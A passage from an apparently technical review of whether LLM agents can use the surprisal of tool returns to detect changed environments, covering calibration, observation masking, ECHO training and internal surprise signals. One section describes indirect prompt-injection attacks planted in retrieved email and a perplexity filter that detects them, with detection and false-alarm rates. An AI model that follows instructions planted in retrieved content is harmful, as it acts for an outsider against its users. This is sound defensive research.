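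A reworded message can also be evidence of a different kind of change. If a tool has returned the same error text for months and suddenly uses new text, its developers have probably updated the software. The Bayes factor for an update may be large even though the error means what it did before. The update matters if it also switched prices from euros to cents, but not if it only corrected the grammar. Surprisal can't distinguish these cases, but the new wording is a reason to check other fields for changes.

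### A perplexity filter on retrieved email

The most direct measurements of a surprisal alarm on retrieved text come from computer security. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind on attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in an email that the agent later reads. One defence was a perplexity filter, tested with Gemini 1.5, a model family now several generations old.

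The filter scores only the part of the context that an outsider could have written, such as the retrieved email. The windowed version averages over a sliding window and uses the highest average as the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to respond. Shi and colleagues call the score a log-likelihood, but they seem to mean perplexity or surprisal, since the unreadable text they want to catch has a low likelihood.

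The filter's threshold was set using harmless emails, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger it. The table covers attacks from an automated search that tends to produce unreadable strings, the only kind of attack the filter is designed to catch.

| Setting | Attacks detected | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, attacks developed on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

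Shi and colleagues also tried several window sizes, and 20 tokens gave the best balance. With this window, the filter detected 81% of attacks with no false alarms, and 90.5% with false alarms on 0.56% of harmless emails. These results are good, but the samples may have been small. One false alarm among 178 emails would give a rate of 0.56%, and detecting 17 and 19 of 21 attacks would give 81% and 90.5%. If there were only 178 harmless emails, seeing no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

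The harmless set appears to have been spam, which is closer to prose than most tool returns. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. For example, a link to a shared document might contain a long string of characters chosen at random from a set of 64. If each character is a token, any 20-token window inside the string has a mean surprisal of $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$ nats and a perplexity of 64, compared with perhaps 10 or 20 for ordinary prose under a good model. Code and mathematics are less extreme, but they are still hard to predict because a programmer can choose almost any name for a new variable and a formula can continue in many valid ways.

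A 2023 benchmark paper on defences against planted instructions had already pointed out that a perplexity threshold depends on the model that computes the score. It proposed scoring clean records with that model and choosing a threshold that flags at most a fixed share of them, such as 1%. Shi and colleagues set their threshold in much the same way. An agent's developer would have to repeat the procedure after every change of model.

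Two models can give similar scores without being interchangeable. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small language models on the last words of sentences. The final probabilities from two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92, but the models reached them in very different ways across their layers. The models' probabilities matched human guesses less well for improbable words, which are the words that would set off an alarm based on surprisal. That may be partly because few people in the sample gave the rarer answers.

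The threshold also has to suit the type of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers that screen text for planted instructions. These classifiers don't compute surprisal, so the results are only an analogy. False-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90% on harmless tool outputs, which Liu collected by replaying the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks. One classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs from one benchmark and 66.9% from the other. Another labeled the message "Password updated." an attack with full confidence.

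Format caused some of the false alarms. In one test, Liu removed the field names from structured tool outputs, leaving the classifier only the values. False alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks detected stayed at about 74%. The equivalent for a surprisal alarm would be to standardize every tool output before scoring it, with sorted keys, uniform whitespace and placeholders for random identifiers. This should remove much of the variation from layout, but it would also hide a repeated identifier, which is the best sign of a stale page.

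Even without the field names, the same classifier in Liu's results caught only 3.0% of attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. Removing irrelevant format lowered its scores on harmless text but did not enable it to recognise attacks in an unfamiliar type of text.

Other defences can also change an observation's surprisal. Shi and colleagues tested spotlighting, which inserts a special marker every eight characters in the untrusted part of an email. They found that it works mainly by disrupting the tokenization of the attack, and that it roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted part. The markers should soon become predictable, but the word fragments between them may not. A surprisal threshold set on unmarked emails would no longer apply.

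### Corrections for the expected surprise

The simplest correction is to use the mean surprisal per token instead of the total. Dividing by the number of characters rather than tokens removes the dependence on the tokenizer, so the nine-digit reference number scores 2.3 nats per character under both tokenizers. But neither version removes the dilution from extra whitespace or distinguishes a random identifier from an unexpected event.

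The TRACER score of Tayebati and colleagues is the mean surprisal $U(x) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} S(x_t)$, where $I$ is the set of tokens left after their filter drops function words, pure numbers and anything above a probability cutoff. They designed the filter for conversation, and it doesn't suit identifiers well. In a hexadecimal identifier, it drops the digits 0 to 9 but keeps most of the letters a to f. Suppose a record contains a status and an eight-digit random identifier, and three letters of the identifier pass the filter, each as a separate token with a surprisal of 2.77 nats. If the status is "delivered", with probability 0.998, and the other tokens are also above the cutoff, only the letters remain and the record scores 2.77. If the status is "cancelled", with probability 0.002, its surprisal is 6.21 nats, but the score rises only to 3.63 because the average includes the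 three meaningless letters.

The cutoff also seems to bias the score, which Tayebati and colleagues describe as an unbiased estimate of the average cross-entropy over content tokens. Whether a token counts depends on how improbable it turned out to be. Suppose a return has 200 content words, and at each position the model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The true average is 0.056 nats. A cutoff of 0.95 discards all the expected words and keeps only the rare ones, so every return with at least one rare word scores 4.6 nats. About 87% of normal returns contain one. The cutoff solves dilution, but only by making a normal return with one ordinary surprise look very unusual.

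Excess surprisal, $E_t = S(x_t) - H_t$, corrects for randomness. It averages zero if the model's probabilities are right, though an unusual token can still have a large excess.

Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, goes one step further and divides the excess by its standard deviation to get a z-score:

$$z_t = \frac{S(x_t) - H_t}{\sqrt{V_t}}, \qquad V_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\bigl[-\ln p(v \mid x_{<t}) - H_t\bigr]^2.$$

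$V_t$ is the variance of the surprisal, sometimes called varentropy. The z-score measures how unusual the surprisal is relative to its normal variation at that position.

If a model gives each of the 16 possible values of a random hexadecimal digit the same probability, the digit has a surprisal of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ nats whichever value appears. If it expects a status word to be "delivered" with probability 0.998 and "cancelled" with probability 0.002, the word has an entropy of $-0.998\ln 0.998 - 0.002\ln 0.002 \approx 0.014$ nats.

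| Token | Surprisal | Entropy | Excess | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hexadecimal digit | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| "delivered" | 0.002 | 0.014 | −0.012 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| "cancelled" | 6.21 | 0.014 | 6.20 | 0.28 | 22.3 |

Excess surprisal works well here. In a record with eight random digits and the status "cancelled", these tokens have a total surprisal of 28.4 nats but an excess of only 6.2 nats, all from the status word.

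The z-score is undefined for the random digit, because it is zero divided by zero. Almost uniform probabilities are worse in practice. Suppose the model gives one digit a probability of 0.0595 and each of the other 15 a probability of 0.0627. When the slightly less probable digit appears, its excess surprisal is only 0.05 nats, but its z-score is 4.0. This happens about once in every 17 digits, so a long random identifier could easily set off an alarm.

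One possible fix is to add a small constant $c$ to the variance:

$$z_t = \frac{S(x_t) - H_t}{\sqrt{V_t + c}}.$$

With $c = 0.01$, the z-score of the digit falls to about 0.5 and that of "cancelled" only to 21, but someone still has to choose $c$.

Another option is to standardize the whole return by dividing its total excess surprisal by $\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}$, because the variances of the excess surprisals add up if the model's probabilities are right. Random digits then add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. But many slightly uncertain tokens can still dilute the signal. If a 200-token record has a status word and 199 other tokens, each with a 1% chance of one alternative, the total surprisal of normal records has a standard deviation of about 6.5 nats. The 6.2 nats from "cancelled" are then less than one standard deviation.

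Ai tested the z-score on a model's written reasoning, not on tool returns. A strong model, Qwen3-Max, wrote out its reasoning on four sets of questions, and a weaker one, Qwen3-8B, scored each token. Ai wanted to find the reasoning steps that the weaker model couldn't predict, and used the z-score because some tokens, such as the first word of a sentence, are hard for any model to predict. Ai split each dataset's questions in half and found that the average z-scores of the two halves rose and fell in similar places, though the pattern differed between datasets and models.

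The weaker model in Ai's method can also assign high surprisal to text it should have been able to predict from the context. Ai adds a constant to the fitted curve partly to allow for this. An agent has the same problem, since a high z-score may come from its own failure to use the context.

### What the corrections miss

These corrections can all fail when an observation uses a synonym for the expected word. Suppose the model gives "delivered" a probability of 0.996 and "cancelled" and "fulfilled" 0.002 each, and the shop uses "fulfilled" for delivered orders. "Fulfilled" and "cancelled" then have the same surprisal (6.21 nats), excess surprisal (6.19 nats) and z-score (15.8), and content filtering keeps both. But "fulfilled" confirms what the agent expected, since the two words for delivery have a combined probability of 0.998, while "cancelled" contradicts it.

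For a field with only a few possible values, a developer can group the synonyms and add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The surprisal of "fulfilled" is then 0.002 nats, and that of "cancelled" stays at 6.21. This requires the full distribution over the next token and some care with values that span several tokens. It won't work for free text, because there are too many ways to say that a parcel is late to list them all.

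An alternative is to compare claims instead of words. *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026) used a language model to break debates and community discussions into simple claims and check each new claim against earlier ones. If a speaker repeated a point in different words, the system left its record unchanged. Across 80 segments, the number of updated claims matched people's ratings of a remark's new information better than sentence entropy did. In an agent, this approach could treat "fulfilled" and "delivered" as the same claim, though Chen and colleagues didn't test tool returns. It would also need extra model calls, whereas surprisal takes almost no extra compute.

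Subtracting the entropy can also hide important changes. If the model gives equal probability to each of the shop's seven order statuses, each has a surprisal of 1.95 nats and an excess of zero. A cancellation then has the same excess as a random digit, although it should change what the agent does next. Similarly, the entropy at the start of an error message may be high because the message could be worded in many ways, and subtracting it reduces the signal from the failure.

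Finally, a random hexadecimal digit is certain to have zero excess surprisal only if the model gives all 16 values equal probability. If the same digit appeared in the same place in the last few returns, the model might give it a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest evenly among the other 15. Any other digit then has a surprisal of 5.0 nats and an excess of 4.4, even though the digit is still random.

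## How well calibrated are an agent's predictions of its observations?

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a random hexadecimal digit repeats by chance and the model then gives a probability of 0.9 to another repeat, it is overconfident, because the digit will come up again only once in 16 times. A surprisal alarm depends on calibration, because a surprisal of 6.2 nats on "cancelled" indicates a one-in-500 event only if tokens that the model rates at 0.002 appear about once in 500 times. No published study appears to have checked calibration on the text that tools return to agents. The nearest evidence comes from measurements of how well models predict such text and how training changes those predictions.

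### What calibration means for a tool return

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that sorts customer messages and labels some of them "billing issue" with a confidence of 0.94. The model is well calibrated if about 94% of those messages really concern billing. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gap over many predictions. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ groups by confidence and takes a weighted average:

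$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in group $B_m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

When a model predicts the tokens of an observation, ECE normally considers only the token that the model gives the highest probability. It can therefore miss the errors that matter most for an alarm, which are those among improbable tokens. In the earlier example of a shop that cancels 10% of its orders, the model gave "delivered" a probability of 0.90 and "cancelled" only 0.002. "Delivered" is correct 90% of the time, so the ECE is zero, yet "cancelled" appears 50 times as often as predicted. Errors among improbable tokens are also hard to detect because examples are scarce. If a model correctly gives a token a probability of 0.002 in 1,000 places, the token will appear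 about twice.

These errors affect the estimated probability that the environment has changed. In the earlier example, a lookup failed 1% of the time normally and 50% of the time after a change, and one failure raised the probability of a change from 1% to 34%. If the model instead puts the normal failure rate at only 0.1%, the Bayes factor rises from 50 to 500, and one failure raises the probability of a change to 83%.

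*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that calibration at individual steps need not imply calibration over a whole run. For example, if failures come in bursts, a model that gives every lookup a 1% chance of failure can be right on average, but its surprisal at the second failure in a row will be far too high.

Research on calibration in agents has mostly studied the agent's own output. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the log-probabilities of the tokens in the agent's actions, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to forecast whether they will succeed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that verification tools kept agents grounded, while tools that supply noisy evidence made them overconfident. That confidence is in the agent's answer, though, not in its prediction of the tool's reply.

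### Why low cross-entropy is not enough

Researchers more often report cross-entropy, which limits a model's average error because it is the sum of that error and the text's own entropy. For example, a model with a cross-entropy of 0.07 nats per token on terminal output has an average error of at most 0.07 nats per token. But a model within that limit can still make errors that would cause false or missed alarms.

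Suppose that at every position one token appears 99% of the time and a single alternative appears 1% of the time. An overconfident model gives them 0.999 and 0.001, and its cross-entropy is

$$-0.99\ln 0.999 - 0.01\ln 0.001 \approx 0.070.$$

On slightly more varied text, where the alternative appears 1.3% of the time, a model with exactly correct probabilities has a cross-entropy of about 0.069. The two models' scores are nearly the same, but their alarms would behave very differently. Over 1,000 tokens, the overconfident model predicts one token with a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but ten occur. The calibrated model predicts 13 tokens with a surprisal of 4.3 nats, and about 13 occur.

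Excess surprisal can reveal the difference because it averages zero when the probabilities are right. The overconfident model has an average entropy of 0.008 nats but an average surprisal of 0.070 nats. This check can still miss errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence about database records and underconfidence about error messages.

Averaging over tokens also hides errors. In a 200-token order record where the other 199 tokens each have probability 0.99, the model that underrates cancellations has a cross-entropy of 0.0136 nats per token, compared with 0.0116 for a model that rates them correctly. Few benchmarks would detect a difference of 0.002 nats.

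High cross-entropy is not evidence of bad calibration either, since even a perfectly calibrated model scores 2.77 nats on every random hexadecimal digit.

### Training that leaves observations out

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, usually including code, logs and web pages. They then fine-tune it on example runs and often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. In these later stages, they usually apply observation masking, which keeps tool returns in the context but excludes them from the training loss.

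*ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training agents to query databases, gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, training would reward the model for memorising the rows of particular databases and would corrupt the reinforcement-learning update with tokens that the model never chose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, warns that a model which learns to predict tool output may start to write that output itself instead of calling the tool, and that the training loss will keep falling smoothly while this happens.

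Masking means that nothing after pretraining corrects the model's predictions of tool returns. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that pretrained models generally have well-calibrated next-token probabilities, but later training significantly degrades this calibration. Even a pretrained model's good average calibration may not extend to a private order system's records, which are unlikely to resemble the pretraining text.

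The type of training loss seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a fine-tuned version, and a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Only the version trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that the other two were trained with proper losses, such as cross-entropy, which are lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For an agent, however, the mask limits this benefit to the text the agent writes.

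Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested what masking does to predictions of terminal output. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 example runs, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|},$$

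where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of action tokens and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of observation tokens. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary masking, and $\lambda = 1$ counts both kinds of token equally.

The researchers then scored terminal output from 300 runs that the models had not trained on. The model fine-tuned with masking predicted this output worse than the pretrained model across most of each observation, while the one fine-tuned without masking predicted it better, including on error lines and shell prompts. Even with masking, fine-tuning on actions changes the weights that the model also uses to predict observations, and those predictions get worse as a side effect.

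Zhang and colleagues traced this to the gradients, which show how training would adjust the weights to improve each kind of prediction. At the start, the gradients for actions and observations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 10 to 20 training steps, this had fallen to the noise level, so learning to act no longer helped the model predict observations. By the end of masked training, the observation gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient, compared with about half as large when both kinds of token counted toward the loss. The ratio was so high partly because the action gradient became small once the model had learned the actions.

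The success rates did not bear out the warning about invented tool output. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on observations solved 7.2% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 5.6% for the masked version. The larger model trained on observations did slightly worse than its masked version on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks when it had 16 tries. A model trained on observations alone solved no tasks.

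### ECHO

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added observation prediction to reinforcement learning instead. The agent runs commands in a terminal and receives a reward if its solution passes a set of tests. ECHO adds the cross-entropy of the terminal output to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

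Here $\mathcal{O}'$ contains only the output of the agent's commands, not the standard warnings that the software adds when the agent formats a command badly. Training needs no extra runs or forward passes, because the model already computes these probabilities.

To test prediction, the Microsoft team had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, attempt 271 tasks eight times each, then measured the smaller models' cross-entropy on the terminal output from these 2,168 runs. Using another model's runs prevents a model from scoring well just by choosing commands with predictable results. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the cross-entropy, while ECHO reduced it in every case. The table gives cross-entropy in nats per token.

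| Model | Tasks | Without ECHO | With ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Same kind as in training | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unfamiliar, 71-task set | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unfamiliar, 100-task set | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same kind as in training | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Unfamiliar, 71-task set | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | Unfamiliar, 100-task set | 0.30 | 0.23 |

These are clear improvements in prediction, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not measure calibration. Training on cross-entropy should help calibration, since it is a proper loss. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict users' next "like", after which an 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of only 0.0056 and a 3-billion-parameter one had 0.0087. This is a distant analogy, because that task has a narrow set of outcomes, while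 terminal output can contain almost anything.

ECHO also widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Qwen3-8B's cross-entropy was about 1.6 times as high on the 71 unfamiliar tasks as on the familiar ones before the extra training, and more than four times as high afterwards. This could make surprisal a better sign that an agent is on an unfamiliar task, but a threshold set on the training tasks would then flag much ordinary output on other tasks.

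Surprisal did not increase with task difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved fewer of the 100 unfamiliar tasks than of the 71, but it predicted the terminal output of the 100 better.

During training, cross-entropy on terminal output levelled off at 0.05–0.10 nats. Shrivastava and colleagues call this the irreducible entropy of the terminal, caused by things like variable filenames and byte counts. That is probably part of the explanation, but the loss is only an upper limit on the entropy of the text, and some of it may be model error that a larger model would remove.

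Weights $\lambda$ on the observation loss between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well. At 0.1, the agent's performance levelled off or got worse, and at 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless behaviour with easily predicted terminal output. The collapse probably comes from interference in the shared weights. The loss does not directly reward an agent for choosing predictable commands, because the output is already fixed when the loss is computed. Low surprisal on an agent's own runs can therefore mean that it has learned how the terminal works or that it has stopped doing anything useful.

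The team also continued training one model on the observation loss alone, with no reward. On harder tasks, the agent often made malformed calls or got stuck in loops, and the researchers warn that the model can then learn to predict its own failures instead of the environment. They avoided this by keeping only runs in which every call was valid. Without that filter, a surprisal alarm would be less sensitive to failed calls, since a model that has seen many of them will give the resulting error messages a high probability.

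### Tokens that are not worth learning

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that plain cross-entropy can be a poor way to train an agent on its observations. The experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. WebShop pages contain product codes and brand names that the model can't predict, and cross-entropy devotes a disproportionate share of the training to them.

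They replaced the usual loss for each token, $-\ln p$, with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. For a random hexadecimal digit with a probability of 1/16, this reduces the training signal at the output from 0.94 to 0.06. They also dropped every token that the model already gave a probability above 0.2. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
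|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With cross-entropy on observations | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| With the new loss on observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |

The new loss clearly did better than cross-entropy. The evidence that cross-entropy is worse than no observation training is weaker, because results without observation training varied by more than four percentage points between training runs. Lu and colleagues also found that shuffling the pairs of actions and observations removed most of the gain, so the benefit seems to come from learning what each action does.

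The loss that helps the agent most could make its surprisal less trustworthy, because $1-p$ is not a proper loss. If 90% of orders are delivered, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "delivered" a probability of 1, which would make every cancellation infinitely surprising. Dropping tokens with a probability above 0.2 prevents that but causes another error. "Delivered" no longer affects training, while each "cancelled" raises its own probability until it reaches 0.2, twice the true rate. These are the limits under this loss alone, and a real training run may stop well short of them. Lu and colleagues measured task success but did not measure calibration.

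*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model when its predicted next state is similar in meaning to the real one, without using token probabilities. This avoids penalising different wording, but it does not directly train the model to assign the right probability to any particular string.

### Reading its own text and other text

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, also makes a model's uncertainty depend on whose text it is reading. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token predictions was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without chat formatting.

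Those two kinds of text differ in many ways, so a second experiment gives better evidence. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and Llama read all the answers, formatted as its own turn, as the user's turn or as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and lowest of all when they appeared as its own turn. The pretrained version of Llama did not have clearly lower entropy on its own text, and formatting had at most a modest effect.

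The advantage for a model's own text was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats at around 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, through training. After fine-tuning, it had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Preference optimization extended the effect to the other formats, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Part of the effect seems to come from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was.

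These comparisons used assistant turns, user turns and plain text, not tool returns. A tool return is usually text the agent didn't write, so its entropy is probably closer to that of a user's message than to that of the agent's own replies. If so, the agent's own text is a poor baseline for observations. An exception would be a coding agent that prints a file it has just written, since that observation is the agent's own text.

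The chat format may also matter. Some formats put tool returns inside the user's turn, while others give them a separate role. This difference alone could lead two agents to assign different probabilities to the same order record.

A model that samples directly from its own probabilities is calibrated on its own replies, however low their entropy, because each token appears as often as those probabilities imply. Overconfidence can only show up on text from another source. If some of the model's confidence in the assistant's turn carries over to tool returns, ordinary variation in those returns would have too much surprisal. G. and Lindsey's results make this worth testing. A developer could place the same records in different roles and compare mean surprisal with mean entropy in each.

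*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a related effect in question answering, where instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

### Environments that are always surprising

Observations can also have high surprisal for a model throughout, even when nothing in the environment changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured the perplexity of state descriptions under Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared three puzzle games (Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku) with ALFWorld and WebShop. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

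| Environment | Perplexity | Mean surprisal per token (nats) | Possible values of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 163.9 | 5.1 | 7 |
| FrozenLake | 187.1 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Sudoku | 15.5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 6.0 | 1.8 | — |
| WebShop | 11.7 | 2.5 | — |

The average Sokoban token is almost as surprising as "cancelled" in the order record, although the game's rules never change. An alarm with a surprisal threshold set on ALFWorld would probably go off on nearly every Sokoban board.

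Chen and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which would give a perplexity of 7 in Sokoban if each token were one cell. The comparison is rough because a tokenizer may merge a row of wall symbols into one token. They describe perplexity as a sign of how familiar the text is to the model, not as a calibrated measure of the environment's entropy.

Adding a plain description of the board, with the coordinates of the player and the boxes, reduced perplexity to 19.6 in Sokoban and 15.4 in FrozenLake. Some of this drop may be due to dilution, because the added text is easier to predict than the board and doesn't change how uncertain the game itself is.

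Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, instead asked models to write the environment's next response and counted exact matches. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SciWorld (simulated science tasks), TextWorld (a text adventure) and StableToolBench (simulated calls to real software services). The table gives the share of exact matches.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
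|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

A small model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of runs predicted observations much better than a far stronger model that had seen only a few examples. Three examples also improved predictions a lot in most environments. An agent's early observations from a new tool will therefore probably be more surprising than later ones, simply because it has not yet seen how the tool responds.

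These scores may overstate how well a working agent would predict its observations. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the models received a full description of the starting state, including things that an agent would have to discover. However, exact-match scoring counts a correct reply in different words as wrong, which Li and colleagues acknowledge for TextWorld.

A model that predicts 65% of responses correctly is well calibrated if it gives its predictions an average probability of about 0.65, and if average probability also matches accuracy within each group of more and less confident predictions. The difference between calibration and accuracy is clearest on StableToolBench, where a model could fail to predict any long reply exactly but still give sensible probabilities to every part of it.

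Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ObsSpec*, found that much terminal output is easy to predict. They trained a small model with 0.6 billion parameters to guess a command's output so that the agent could start its next step before the command finished. The guesses matched the real output exactly in 66.4% of attempts. They kept training the small model alongside the agent because the agent's commands change as it learns.

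A similar set-up could test calibration over whole observations. A developer could record the probability of each predicted output, group the predictions by probability, and count how often the predictions in each group matched the real output. Montgomery and colleagues' method doesn't need this check because it discards every wrong guess.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold on surprisal is unlikely to work across models, tools and training stages. If Qwen3-8B's average surprisal on familiar terminal output is 0.29 nats per token, a 200-token output totals about 58 nats. After ECHO training, the same output would total about 14 nats. A threshold of 80 nats might be reasonable before training but would miss almost every change after it. The cross-entropy of the standard warnings in that study fell even more when they were part of the training loss, from about 5.6 nats per token to less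 than 0.05 within 60 steps.

Calibration would make a threshold easier to transfer between settings, because a given surprisal would have the same meaning in each. It would not make the number of alarms equal across them. A calibrated model would still give high surprisal to every random identifier and low surprisal to an empty list from a broken search tool, as in the earlier examples.

Setting the threshold from clean text, as the Google DeepMind team did with harmless emails, works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If a developer scores 99 clean returns from one tool and uses the highest score as the threshold, the next clean return has a 1% chance of exceeding it, as long as it comes from the same conditions. However, collecting 99 returns from a rarely used tool could take dozens of runs.

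Continuously updating the threshold from recent returns would adjust it to new versions of a tool or model, but also to the changes that the alarm should catch. If a shop starts to cancel unpaid orders and the baseline includes the first hundred cancellations, the next one will look normal.

A separate model could also score the returns and stay fixed while the agent's model changes, so that the agent's training would not shift the scores. Outsiders would have to use a separate model anyway for a closed agent. The result with a 0.6-billion-parameter model suggests that the scorer could be small, but it would still need new baselines when the agent began to use new commands.

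## Does an agent act on its own surprise, and can it be made to?

A well-chosen threshold is useful only if something happens when a score crosses it. A model can assign a tool return low probability without forming an internal record that its prediction was wrong, and such a record need not change the agent's next action. There is some evidence on each point, but it comes from different models and tasks. Nobody appears to have traced a single tool return from its surprisal, through the network, to the agent's next action.

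### A signal inside the network

To use a token's surprisal, the network would have to compare the token with the prediction it made one position earlier. G. and Lindsey found signs that Llama-3.1-70B does this. They grouped the network's hidden states (the lists of numbers passed between layers) by the surprisal of the token it had just read. The groups' average states formed a curve ordered from low surprisal to high.

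This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. G. and Lindsey next took fixed contexts and appended one token from the model's own distribution, sometimes the most probable one and sometimes a less likely one. They then measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it and $S$ the token's surprisal, the results roughly followed a straight line:

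$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

For example, suppose $a$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is zero. If the expected surprisal is 2 nats and the actual surprisal is 6, the model's entropy at the next position rises from 2 nats to 2.4. The measured value of $a$ was similar for the pretrained model and the chat model, with and without chat formatting. With chat formatting, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

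An unusual word can also make the rest of a sentence harder to predict, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the internal signal. To do that, G. and Lindsey kept the text the same and pushed the hidden states towards the average for high or low surprisal. Output entropy rose when they pushed towards high surprisal and fell when they pushed towards low, so the surprise signal does affect how uncertain the model is about its next words. A similar intervention on the network's representation of its own entropy moved output entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text, across a range of 0.93 nats.

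This may not help an agent much, because higher entropy makes its next words more varied, which is different from stopping to check a record. In Xu and colleagues' shop tests, failed calls tended to lower the entropy of the agent's next action. G. and Lindsey used simple questions and web passages, and they say they don't know how their results carry over to agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with tool outputs.

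Asking the agent whether it was surprised might not reveal the signal either. In another experiment, Llama was told that someone else might have written the beginning of its answer, and was asked to judge whether this had happened. Altering what the network had stored about the user's question could reverse its verdict. The part of this change in the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. The model's explicit report seems to use a different mechanism from the one that raises its entropy. The experiment concerned the model's own replies, so it is only a guess that the same is true of questions about a tool return.

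### Solutions that agents found and ignored

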